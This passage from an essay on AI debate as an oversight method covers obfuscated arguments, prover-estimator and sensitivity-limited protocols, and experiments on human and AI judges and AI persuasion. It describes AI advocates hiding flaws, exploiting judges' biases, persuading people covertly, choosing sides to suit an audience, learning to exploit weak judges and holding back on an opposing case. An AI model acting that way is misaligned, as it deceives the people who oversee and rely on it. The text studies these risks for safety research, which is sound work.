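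The adviser's argument could become an obfuscated argument if the adviser had to defend its premises in detail. The first premise, that later people are better off under K than under the codes they would otherwise adopt, might rest on hundreds of smaller claims about what those codes would be and how people would live under them. An opponent might have good reason to think the premise is false without knowing which of the smaller claims to attack. For instance, the opponent might know that earlier generations made similar predictions and were wrong.

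### Human debaters and physics questions

Barnes and Christiano came across the problem while testing debate with people. Their debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for the wrong answer to every physics question they were studying. Their examples include problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each argument branched into many small claims, and they saw no easy way to find the flaw without examining every one.

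The honest arguments were also long. In Barnes and Christiano's examples, the debater had filled in less than half of the argument and already needed about 30 claims. Where the two sides disagreed about a final claim, their confidence differed only slightly, at most between about 100% and 96%. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to expect.

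Part of the difficulty is that experts often can't explain how they know something. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may be right to be 90% confident of an answer but unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. A reply in the comments adds that an obfuscated argument might well look suspicious to an expert because the approach feels messier than it should. That helps only if the expert can explain the suspicion to the judge.

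Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would probably reveal a flaw in a bad one. The argument must be either short enough for this check to work or so robust that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong.

### Two earlier remedies

One remedy is to make the arguer write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. An arguer who claimed that RSA-2048 has no factors would then have to list more divisions than any computer could perform. But many honest arguments are also too long to write out, and debate was attractive because it could settle a huge argument by examining a small part of it.

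*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from 2024, considers letting the opponent set a test. The opponent multiplies two primes of its own choosing and asks a fresh copy of the arguer, which hasn't seen the debate, whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Because the opponent knows the answer, it can expose a copy that wrongly claims to know. The post adds that this won't always work, because for some problems nobody can efficiently make up a similar question together with its answer. A reader asked what would happen if the copy said it didn't know. The reply was that this would count against the arguer only if the test question was about as hard as the one being debated, and that the researchers didn't know how to make that condition precise.

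### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the opponent be openly uncertain. They call the arguer the *prover* and the opponent the *estimator*. The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. It only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong. The first version of the paper appeared in June 2025, and a revision in July 2026 corrected an error in its main theorem. The revised protocol works like this:

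1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes, and the prover gets a small reward that is larger, on average, the more the estimator agrees.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. The prover breaks the claim into smaller claims that together settle it.
4. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false among the smaller claims.
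5. These probabilities imply a new probability for the claim under discussion. If it differs from the estimator's previous figure, the prover gains if it predicted the direction of the difference and loses if it predicted the opposite.
6. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and the debate returns to step 2 with higher stakes.
7. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the claim that is left, and the prover gains or loses depending on how that verdict compares with the estimator's probability.

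Suppose the prover claims that a product of two primes is itself prime. It divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 100 ranges and claims that each contains no factor. One of these claims is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator has run a quick primality test, so it gives the main claim a probability of 0. It gives each of the 100 smaller claims a 99% probability of being true, given that exactly one is false. These figures are consistent, like the beliefs of someone who expects each lottery ticket to lose but knows that one will win.

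The prover now has to pick a range and say whether the estimate of 0.99 is too low or too high. If it says "too low" and the judge settles the matter, it gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the range contains no factor and loses 0.99 in the other case, which averages to zero. Saying "too high" is no better, so a prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't benefit from hiding it.

### Stability and sensitivity

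But a dishonest estimator could use the same tactic against an honest prover. Suppose the number is prime, so all 100 smaller claims are true. The estimator can still give the main claim a probability of 0, call each smaller claim 99% likely, and say that exactly one is false. It is then completely wrong about the main claim but off by only 0.01 on each smaller one, so the honest prover can expose only a tiny error. To make up for this, the stakes would have to rise a hundredfold from one round to the next.

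The tactic doesn't work if the argument is stable. *Stability* means that small errors about the supporting claims can cause only small errors about the conclusion. More exactly, suppose that the estimator's probability for each smaller claim is off by at most ε. The argument is stable with parameter ρ if the resulting probability for the main claim is off by at most

ρ × ε,

whatever ε is and however the errors are related. The mistake in the first version was to limit the error in each claim's probability given the claims before it, when the limit should have applied to its overall probability.

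The smallest ρ that works is the argument's *sensitivity*, so stable arguments are those with low sensitivity. For a deductive argument with q premises, it is q, as Adams's bound would suggest. For an argument that relies on a majority, it is the number of claims in the argument's favour divided by the number that would have to be false to overturn it. Suppose the conclusion is that most of 99 studies show a drug to be effective, and 66 of them do. A majority is 50, so 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong, and the sensitivity is 66 divided by 17, or about 4.

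| Argument | False claims needed to overturn it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 studies support the drug | 50 | 2 |
| 66 of 99 studies support the drug | 17 | about 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the drug | 1 | 50 |
| The adviser's five premises | 1 | 5 |
| A proof with 100 premises | 1 | 100 |

Sensitivity also determines how well a judge can do by checking claims at random. If an arguer lists 66 supporting studies but there is no real majority, at least 17 of the 66 must be misdescribed. A judge who checks one at random therefore has at least a one in four chance of finding a misdescribed study, and a judge who checks ten will find one at least 94% of the time. The same would be true if the arguer listed 6,600 of 9,900 studies.

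With 50 studies out of 99, a single misdescribed study is enough to make the conclusion false. A judge who checks one of the 50 at random has only a one in 50 chance of finding it, and has to check them all to be sure. Similarly, if one of the adviser's five premises is false, a judge who checks four at random will miss it one time in five, so sampling the premises of a deductive argument saves the judge no work over checking every one.

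### What prover-estimator debate guarantees

The protocol has different guarantees for honest and dishonest provers, and only the guarantee for honest provers requires stability. If the prover knows the answers to all the smaller claims and can divide the question in a stable way, answering honestly guarantees it an average score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds after which the judge steps in. This holds whatever the estimator does and however much computing power it has.

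If the argument is unstable, an honest prover has no such assurance, but a dishonest one still can't gain by lying. For any prover, some estimator limits the prover's average score to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small allowance for error. A prover that could have been honest throughout therefore loses about a tenth of its reward if it lies on one question in ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, because when the protocol fails, it does so by rejecting good arguments.

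The guarantees concern average scores, so a judge can't use them to determine whether the prover is right on a particular question. They show that training by these rules would reward honesty. A judge who has to decide about K only once would get indirect protection at best, from an adviser whose training had rewarded honesty.

The estimator may also need a lot of computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove an upper limit that contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. This factor is about 33,000 for five claims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only if each step has few claims. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its method of constructing one requires the true answers, so developers would have to find one by training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each change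 to the prover so that it keeps up.

### Letting the opponent reject a delicate case

The three researchers who had found and fixed the error in the theorem also published a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, let the opponent win by showing that the arguer's case is too sensitive:

1. The arguer answers the question, breaks it into smaller claims, and says which of them are true.
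2. The opponent calculates the sensitivity of this case. If it is above an agreed limit, the arguer loses at once.
3. Otherwise the opponent picks one of the smaller claims at random, giving more weight to claims that matter more to the outcome. The arguer has to defend its answer to that claim in the same way.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the claim that is left. The arguer wins if its answer to that claim was right.

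The opponent only has to understand how the claims combine. It doesn't need to know which claim is false or estimate how likely each one is. An arguer therefore gains nothing by hiding the flaw where neither side can find it. If the case depends on one hidden flaw among a hundred claims, it is too sensitive. If the case is stable, its conclusion can be false only when so many claims are false that a random pick has a good chance of hitting one.

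An honest arguer who knows the answers and has a case below the limit always wins. An arguer who gives the wrong answer to the main question loses with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d, where ρ is now the agreed limit and d is the number of rounds. With a limit of 4 and three rounds, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 debates on the same question would catch the arguer at least 95% of the time. That is a lot of debates, but far fewer than the 970,299 claims at the bottom if every claim splits into 99 others.

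These guarantees improve on prover-estimator debate in two ways. They apply to each question, not just on average, so a judge who decides only once can use them. Each side also does best by playing honestly whatever the other side does, whereas in prover-estimator debate the estimator's winning strategy depends on what the prover does.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a *black box*, meaning that it can put questions to people but can't use any knowledge of how they arrive at their answers. Suppose a case has three rounds and every step has a sensitivity of at least 4. Any such method of checking the case that is right at least 95% of the time, whether the case is good or bad, must then ask for at least 58 human judgments. This is true even if the checker sees the whole case in advance and has an honest opponent to help.

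For a single deductive step with 100 separate premises, the same formula gives 90 judgments. No other set of rules would make it enough to check only a few of the premises. This doesn't contradict the result about reading 23 bits, because Li and colleagues count the opponent's questions as well as the judge's. An opponent needs no questions to point out a wrong step it already knows about, but it has to search for the wrong step in an obfuscated argument.

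A protocol could do better only by breaking one of the proof's assumptions. Li and colleagues wonder whether it could use the opponent's ability to solve the same problems as the arguer. It could also stop treating human judgment as a black box, but they think it implausible that anyone could, in effect, read the code behind that judgment.

### Correct arguments that lose

Both protocols reject some correct arguments. A sound proof with a hundred premises has a sensitivity of 100, so if the limit is 4, the opponent wins without disputing any step. Li and colleagues defend this by arguing that human judgments are imprecise, and that people should be suspicious of a case that fails if any one of many such judgments is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could put mathematical claims into a form that a computer can check, and use debate for the rest. The rest would include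 moral claims that a computer can't check, such as whether fixing K violates the rights of people not yet born.

With a limit of 4, the adviser's argument loses immediately, whether or not its premises are true. With a limit of 5, it can be debated, but this kind of debate adds little because the judge could check all five premises.

The adviser might try to make the case more stable by adding arguments. Suppose it offers three arguments that share no premises, each with five premises and each enough on its own to establish the conclusion. This does not reduce the sensitivity. If the conclusion is false, each argument must contain at least one false premise, so at least three of the 15 premises are false. A random pick still has only a one in five chance of finding one, and the sensitivity is still 5.

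In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, their announcement of the first version, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say that a stable version of an argument exists whenever its basic claims have enough independent evidence. The construction takes majority votes, a method that goes back to John von Neumann. They add that somebody must have reason to believe that the evidence is independent, and they leave open how often people can tell.

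The adviser could perhaps find such evidence for the first premise in the records of many societies that adopted codes like K. The fifth premise, that an act is right if it makes later people better off and violates nobody's rights, is harder to support this way. The adviser could point to a hundred acts that fit the principle and seem right, but if the judge's reactions to them all come from the same upbringing, they may all be wrong for the same reason. Even a large majority of reactions in favor of the principle would then prove little about whether it is true.

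### How far the problem is solved

Several people raised doubts in the comments under the 2025 announcement, including Beth Barnes, who had described the problem together with Christiano. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think the protocol solved the examples from the original post. A protocol can always avoid accepting dishonest arguments by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The original problem was to tell the honest ones among these from the dishonest ones, but the stability requirement rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be right. The revised definition measures sensitivity differently but still penalises such arguments, and the optimality result suggests that this is hard to avoid.

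Barnes saw two grounds for hope. The first was that obfuscated arguments may turn out to be rare, or that most of what AI systems know may have a reasonably short and stable argument behind it. She thought the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. The second was that someone might find a protocol that detects when the debaters could locate a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians can often do this with a proposed lemma, because their concepts let them see quickly whether it is right. Geoffrey Irving agreed with her and said that most later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem.

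Another reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two have similar abilities, and that a much stronger prover could win with arguments the estimator can't handle. Li and colleagues' protocol is safer in this respect, because the opponent's random choice works no matter how clever the arguer is.

All these results are about whether the verdict is right. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true claims to show the judge.

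The results also assume that the judge's final decisions are correct. Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people had a systematic bias, such as rating claims with a negative tone as improbable. The prover writes the smaller claims and chooses which one to pursue, so it could steer the debate towards claims that the judge will get wrong. Irving answered that debate is a fast way of evaluating an enormous number of human judgments. If people would reach the wrong answer even after considering every branch of the argument, debate may reach it too. He thought that some protocols might resist some kinds of systematic error, but called this a big issue that needed more work.

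This is a serious limitation for moral questions. Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that someone could believe debate works for deciding whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, and still doubt that it could argue people out of mistaken moral sentiments. They suggested using several judges, training them, or finding out which questions people judge badly and not relying on debate for those. Stability gives limited protection, because in an argument with a sensitivity of 4, the conclusion can be wrong every time if the judge is wrong about each supporting claim a quarter of the time. An adviser who has studied the judge's intuitions about rights may be able to find claims that the judge gets wrong more often than that.

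## What experiments show about people and models who judge advocates

Whether an adviser can exploit a judge's mistakes in this way depends on how judges behave. Researchers have tested thousands of people and many AI models as judges of advocates, mostly on questions of policy and fact. Few of these experiments were designed to study how advocates select arguments. But an advocate assigned an answer to defend is in much the same position as the adviser, because the conclusion is fixed and the advocate chooses only the arguments.

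### Do people allow for selection?

The experiments on faint praise and hidden sticks found that people can draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. But those participants could easily imagine the missing evidence, whereas arguments that somebody drafted and threw away are much harder to imagine.

Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, gave 124 students short arguments about issues such as animal testing, the death penalty and school uniforms. Each student read six arguments on each of three issues. On one issue all six supported the proposal under discussion, on another all six opposed it, and on the third there were three on each side. On average, the students' opinions shifted towards the side they had read, and hardly changed after a mixed set.

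The set for each issue was chosen at random, so a one-sided set was no evidence about the issue. The mixed set was the closest to what students would have read without selection, and its average effect was about zero, so nearly all the movement on the other issues was due to the choice of arguments. Students also rated an argument about the same whether or not it came with arguments for the other side, so one-sidedness didn't make them more critical. However, nobody mentioned selection to them, and they had no particular reason to suspect that anyone was trying to persuade them. People might do better after a warning.

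*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a warning of this kind. 1,500 people each discussed a British policy proposal with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. Only the notice about the chatbot varied between participants. Telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also supports giving people a general warning before such a conversation.

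A warning made less difference in *Just the Facts* (2026), which studied conversations where an AI model argues people out of conspiracy theories. Participants who knew that the AI would try to persuade them still lowered their belief by about 9 points. The warning reduced the AI's effect by an estimated 1.8 points, though the data are compatible with anything from a 6-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase. The AI became clearly less effective only when the researchers told it not to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Perhaps a good fact against a conspiracy theory is convincing whoever presents it, whereas the strength of the case for a policy depends more on what the campaign left out.

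All these experiments measure how much people changed their views without establishing how much they should have, so a warning that seems to work may also be making people give good arguments too little weight.

People may also be less critical of an AI advocate than of a human one. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and tried to persuade them. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and were more likely to change their minds. In pilot studies, many people described an AI's position as fixed, so participants may have seen little point in arguing with it. But listeners also find out which premises are weak by arguing back.

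### How far a single advocate can move people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first two, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model arguing for it, and rated it again. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders raised the ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how many more points the AI raised them.

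| Human persuaders | Points gained | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the elite debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching didn't significantly improve their results.

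The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. A listener who receives 300 words at a time has many claims to assess and little time for each, and may accept each one because it doesn't look wrong. The doubts about those claims can still add up, as Adams's bound implies.

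The effect isn't limited to ratings on a scale. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. But none of this shows that people were persuaded more than they should have been. The policy proposals have no agreed right answer, and someone who learns relevant facts about a policy should often change their mind.

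Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, think experiments like these probably overstate the danger to democracy. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument changed opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

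The covert chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, while the open conversation was about persuading the user from the start, so the results don't show that an argument works better in the open. Velez and colleagues point out that chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. That is reassuring about ordinary chatbot use, but less so about a judge who has to decide whether to fix K. The judge has agreed to hear the adviser out, so their situation is much closer to the open conversation, which moved people by 21 points.

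### Persuasive speakers under formal rules

If people were persuaded mainly by good reasoning, the most persuasive speakers would also do well when strict rules decide who wins. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, using 192 debates about the government's role in health care, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 students and nine AI systems (three versions each of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium).

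The debates followed a formal system in which each speaker defends an opening claim. Speakers can ask for reasons, give reasons, and question, concede or withdraw statements. A speaker loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. Separately, 3,234 people read pairs of excerpts from the debates and chose the more persuasive speaker in each pair.

The AI systems took the first nine places for persuasiveness. Under the formal rules, a student came first and the system that readers had found most persuasive fell to 13th. The student whom readers had placed last came tenth. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the systems are better at sounding persuasive than at arguing well. But the systems as a group could not have ranked higher under the rules than they did for persuasiveness, and their average place under the rules was still better than the students', at 8.0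 against 13.9.

A comparison between the three versions is more relevant to selected arguments. The first version simply wrote its replies. The second drafted candidate sentences and used a separate step to pick the most persuasive ones. The third did the same with the help of a database of political arguments. Averaging the places of the three models gives this pattern:

| Version | Average place for persuasiveness | Average place under the rules |
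|---|---|---|
| Writes replies directly | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| Picks the most persuasive sentences | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| Picks sentences, with a database | 3.0 | 10.7 |

Selecting for persuasiveness made the systems more persuasive to readers but less successful under the rules, as we would expect if the selection favoured sentences that only looked strong. With three models and no significance tests, this result is only suggestive. Success under the rules is also an imperfect measure of good reasoning, because each system judged for itself whether it had conceded. A system could avoid defeat by never conceding, however bad its arguments were.

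### Debate against consultancy

The experiments so far had no right answer to compare people's opinions with. Research on debate between AI systems usually has one, and it often compares debate with *consultancy*. In consultancy, one AI system argues for an assigned answer, which may be wrong, and the judge can question it but hears no opponent. A judge who hears only the adviser is in a similar position.

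Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, summarise the earlier results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a long text. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates of this kind also helped weaker AI judges. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the debaters had no private information, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer without one. Some of the early success may therefore have come from debaters showing the judge useful passages, which doesn't help a judge who can already see the whole text.

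Rahman and colleagues (2025) chose controversial claims about COVID-19 and the climate for their debates, because judges had strong opinions on them, either mainstream or sceptical. Debate again did better than consultancy, though people improved less than in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues.

That experiment used 507 human judgments on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and supersonic aircraft. Each question offered one true and one false statement. About half the judges started with a correct general belief about the subject and half with a mistaken one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

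| What the judges read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant's case | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, with a related question afterwards | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, before discussing it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| A debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The consultancy result counts against relying on a single adviser. Consultants argued for the true statement in some sessions and for the false one in others. If the two kinds of session were about equally common, an accuracy of 49% means that judges sided with a consultant who was wrong about as often as with one who was right. In the earlier model of the search, a and b were about equal, so the judges' agreement was no evidence that the consultant was right, even though consultancy made the judges more confident.

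Debate did better, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but it amounts to about 15 more correct answers in a group of roughly 90 people. This group also started well below the 50% that guessing would give, which left it more room to improve. Its final accuracy was only nine points above that of the consultancy group, a gap that could easily be due to chance with groups of this size. However, accuracy rose in all four groups that read a debate.

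The judges were still wrong 42% of the time after reading a debate. Suppose an onlooker has a credence of 0.2 in a statement and learns only that one of these judges chose it. If the judge is right 57.6% of the time whichever statement is true, the likelihood ratio is 57.6 to 42.4, or about 1.4, so the onlooker's credence should rise only to 0.25. Knowing the judge's confidence would help. Carro and colleagues combined the judges from two of the debate groups and found that when these judges gave a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, they were right 75% of the time. If a judge that confident chose the statement, the onlooker's credence should rise to about 0.43. But the judges were that confident in only 28% of their judgments.

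Combining several people's judgments also helped. Weighting the votes of small groups by confidence raised the share of correct group decisions from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked to each other and 62.2% afterwards.

### When the judge is another model

Developers would prefer to use AI judges, because people are too slow to assess the enormous number of debates that training requires. Carro and colleagues therefore had eight AI models, all weaker than the debaters, judge the same debates. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though this drop may be due to chance, and that of the small model Gemma 3 from 72% to 48%. Most of the eight models could already answer many of the questions correctly without a debate, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy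 and could still lead them to switch to wrong answers.

The researchers also instructed some models to hold a correct or mistaken general belief about the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to use the debate to confirm the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was correct and fell from 13% to 8% when it was mistaken. An opponent had supplied the arguments needed to correct the mistake, but the model did not use them.

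Panels of AI judges had a further problem. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three or seven models in which a narrow majority held one general belief and the rest held the other. The members read a debate, discussed it and gave their answers. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answers during the discussion.

| Panel | Minority was right and gave way | Minority was wrong and gave way |
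|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels made up of copies of one model, judges who were right gave way more often than judges who were wrong, while the reverse was true in varied panels. This difference between the two kinds of panel is clear with seven judges but could be chance with three. Members of the varied panels were different models and had also been assigned different personal backgrounds, so it isn't certain which of these helped. Still, it would be unwise to check the adviser's argument by asking seven copies of one model to agree on a verdict. Requiring agreement reduced accuracy in the three-copy panels from 49% to 44%.

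In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) propose an explanation of when an opponent helps an AI judge. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a computer can check. One model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debate condition, a critic then said whether it agreed and why. No model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, so the model proposing the solution was a more honest adviser than the consultants in most earlier studies.

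The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. In the two failed pairings, the judge checked much less with a critic than without one.

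Where the critic helped, it mostly kept the judge from accepting wrong answers, which is what a judge facing a selected argument needs. Judges' rate of accepting them fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues don't claim that the result would carry over to subjects where nobody can check the answers.

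Training adds another risk because debaters can adapt to the judge. Carro and colleagues cite one recent study in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. They cite another in which debate training reduced *reward hacking*, where a system earns a high score without properly doing its task.

### Judging questions without agreed answers

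Nearly all the experiments on debate use questions with known answers, but whether to fix K has no known answer. Some legal questions are closer to this, since experienced judges can hear the same case and disagree. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) uses 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, each with at least one dissenting judge.

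Four AI models wrote arguments for both sides of each case, and 20 versions of AI models acted as judges. Each judge heard one advocate per side, with the sides assigned at random, so each advocate would have won about half the time if the merits of the case alone decided the outcome. Hearing both sides didn't protect the judges from the better advocate. The stronger advocate in a pair won on average between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge, and the strongest advocate won up to 90% of the time against the weakest.

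This measure can be misleading, because a judge who can't tell good arguments from bad ones will also look hard to sway. Suttle and Lillis therefore ran two further tests. They reversed the order of the two sides, which should make no difference to the verdict. They also had each judge decide the case without any arguments, and then gave it a single argument for the opposite verdict. Three of the judges illustrate the results:

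| Judge | Stronger advocate wins | Verdict changes when the order is reversed | Verdict changes after one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 26% | 93% |
| GPT-5-nano, with minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5-nano appears as independent as Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the first measure only because it could hardly tell the stronger advocate from the weaker one. Its verdict changed more than half the time when the order of the arguments was reversed, and it usually gave in to a one-sided argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was steadier, but it changed its mind 55% of the time when the opposing argument came as a reply to its own earlier verdict.

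An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), did use moral questions. It started with 300 moral dilemmas and other contentious questions, including dilemmas between keeping a promise and obeying the law. The researchers asked four AI models each question five times, took each model's most common answer as its belief, and dropped every question on which any model changed its answer when the wording changed. The models then debated the remaining 145 questions before a weaker AI judge.

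Debaters won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge may have shared many of the debaters' moral opinions, since AI models are trained on similar material, and favoured the side it already agreed with. The judge usually chose the same side of a question whoever argued for it, which fits this explanation. In simultaneous debates, for example, its verdicts on a question agreed about 84% of the time. Some of the dilemmas were easy, however, which would also make the verdicts more consistent.

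Two other results bear more directly on the adviser. Before some debates, the researchers told a model that the judge was a person whose outlook conflicted with the model's own beliefs, and let it choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the side that this judge would prefer, so they were choosing their conclusion as well as their arguments to suit the audience. Another AI model compared arguments without knowing who had written them or what the writer believed. It rated the arguments that models had written against their own beliefs as clearer and more relevant than the ones that matched their beliefs. A judge who takes clarity as a sign of sincerity could therefore be misled.

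The study had no human judges, and without agreed answers it couldn't measure whether debate led the judge to better moral conclusions. Tests like those of Suttle and Lillis partly avoid this problem, because a verdict on K that changes with the order of the speakers or the skill of the advocate is unreliable whatever the right answer is. A steady verdict is less informative, since a judge could give the same wrong answer about K every time.

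None of these experiments tested whether judges discount an argument by the right amount when they are told how many drafts the advocate rejected. Researchers could test this on questions with known answers by letting an advocate choose from one draft, two hundred or five thousand, telling only some judges the number, and comparing how often each group accepts a false conclusion.

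## Rules for deliberators who know the argument was selected

Until somebody runs that experiment, judges have to rely on precautions that nobody has tested well. Each rule below can help the judge assess the adviser's argument, but each can also backfire. The figures use the earlier search model's guesses that a draft has a 2% chance of passing the judge's inspection if its conclusion is true and a 0.2% chance if it is false, and that the judge starts with a credence of 0.2 that fixing K is right. With these guesses, a passing argument chosen from 200 drafts should raise the judge's credence to 0.43.

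### Ask the same arguer for the opposite case

The judge can ask the adviser to search just as hard for arguments against fixing K and hand over the best one. Suppose the adviser writes 200 drafts on each side. If both searches find an argument that passes, the two arguments cancel exactly and the judge's credence stays at 0.2. If only the search in favour of fixing K succeeds, the credence should rise to 0.97, because a real search would probably have found an argument against fixing K if fixing it were wrong.

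This makes the rule dangerous when the arguer doesn't search hard. An adviser who wants K fixed can search lazily the second time and report that nothing turned up. A judge who believes the report will go to 0.97 when the right figure is still 0.43. A judge who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the adviser didn't really try should go only to 0.82, or to 0.55 if the chance is even.

An arguer who argues both sides and is paid according to the decision has a motive to hold back on the second side, since a good argument there weakens the case for the first. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, use this kind of reasoning to explain why giving each cause its own advocate can be better than having one person investigate both.

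Developers can at least test whether an AI system treats opposing views alike. In November 2025 Anthropic released an automated test of this for political topics. Fortune (2025) reported that the standard was "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), scores ranged from 66% for Meta's Llama 4 to 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, though newer models have since replaced those tested.

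But holding back can be hard to spot. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a grader, sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A judge could make the same mistake with a courteous, empty case against fixing K. A good score on everyday political questions also doesn't show how a system will behave when it has a target conclusion.

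### Rate the premises without the conclusion

Judges who know an argument's conclusion may rate its premises by whether they like that conclusion. To avoid this, they can rate the premises before hearing the conclusion, or mixed in with premises from other arguments. This works only if they can't guess the conclusion, which may be hard to prevent in the adviser's case because four of the five premises mention K by name.

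A better disguise is to ask about somebody else's code. The first premise is that later people are better off under K than under the codes they would otherwise adopt. The judge could ask how often this would have been true of a past generation's code, without knowing which generation. The answer might be about half the time. If K seems better than most codes, the judge might settle on 0.6 for the first premise instead of 0.9. With the other four still at 0.9, the premises guarantee a credence of only 0.2 in the conclusion, the judge's starting credence.

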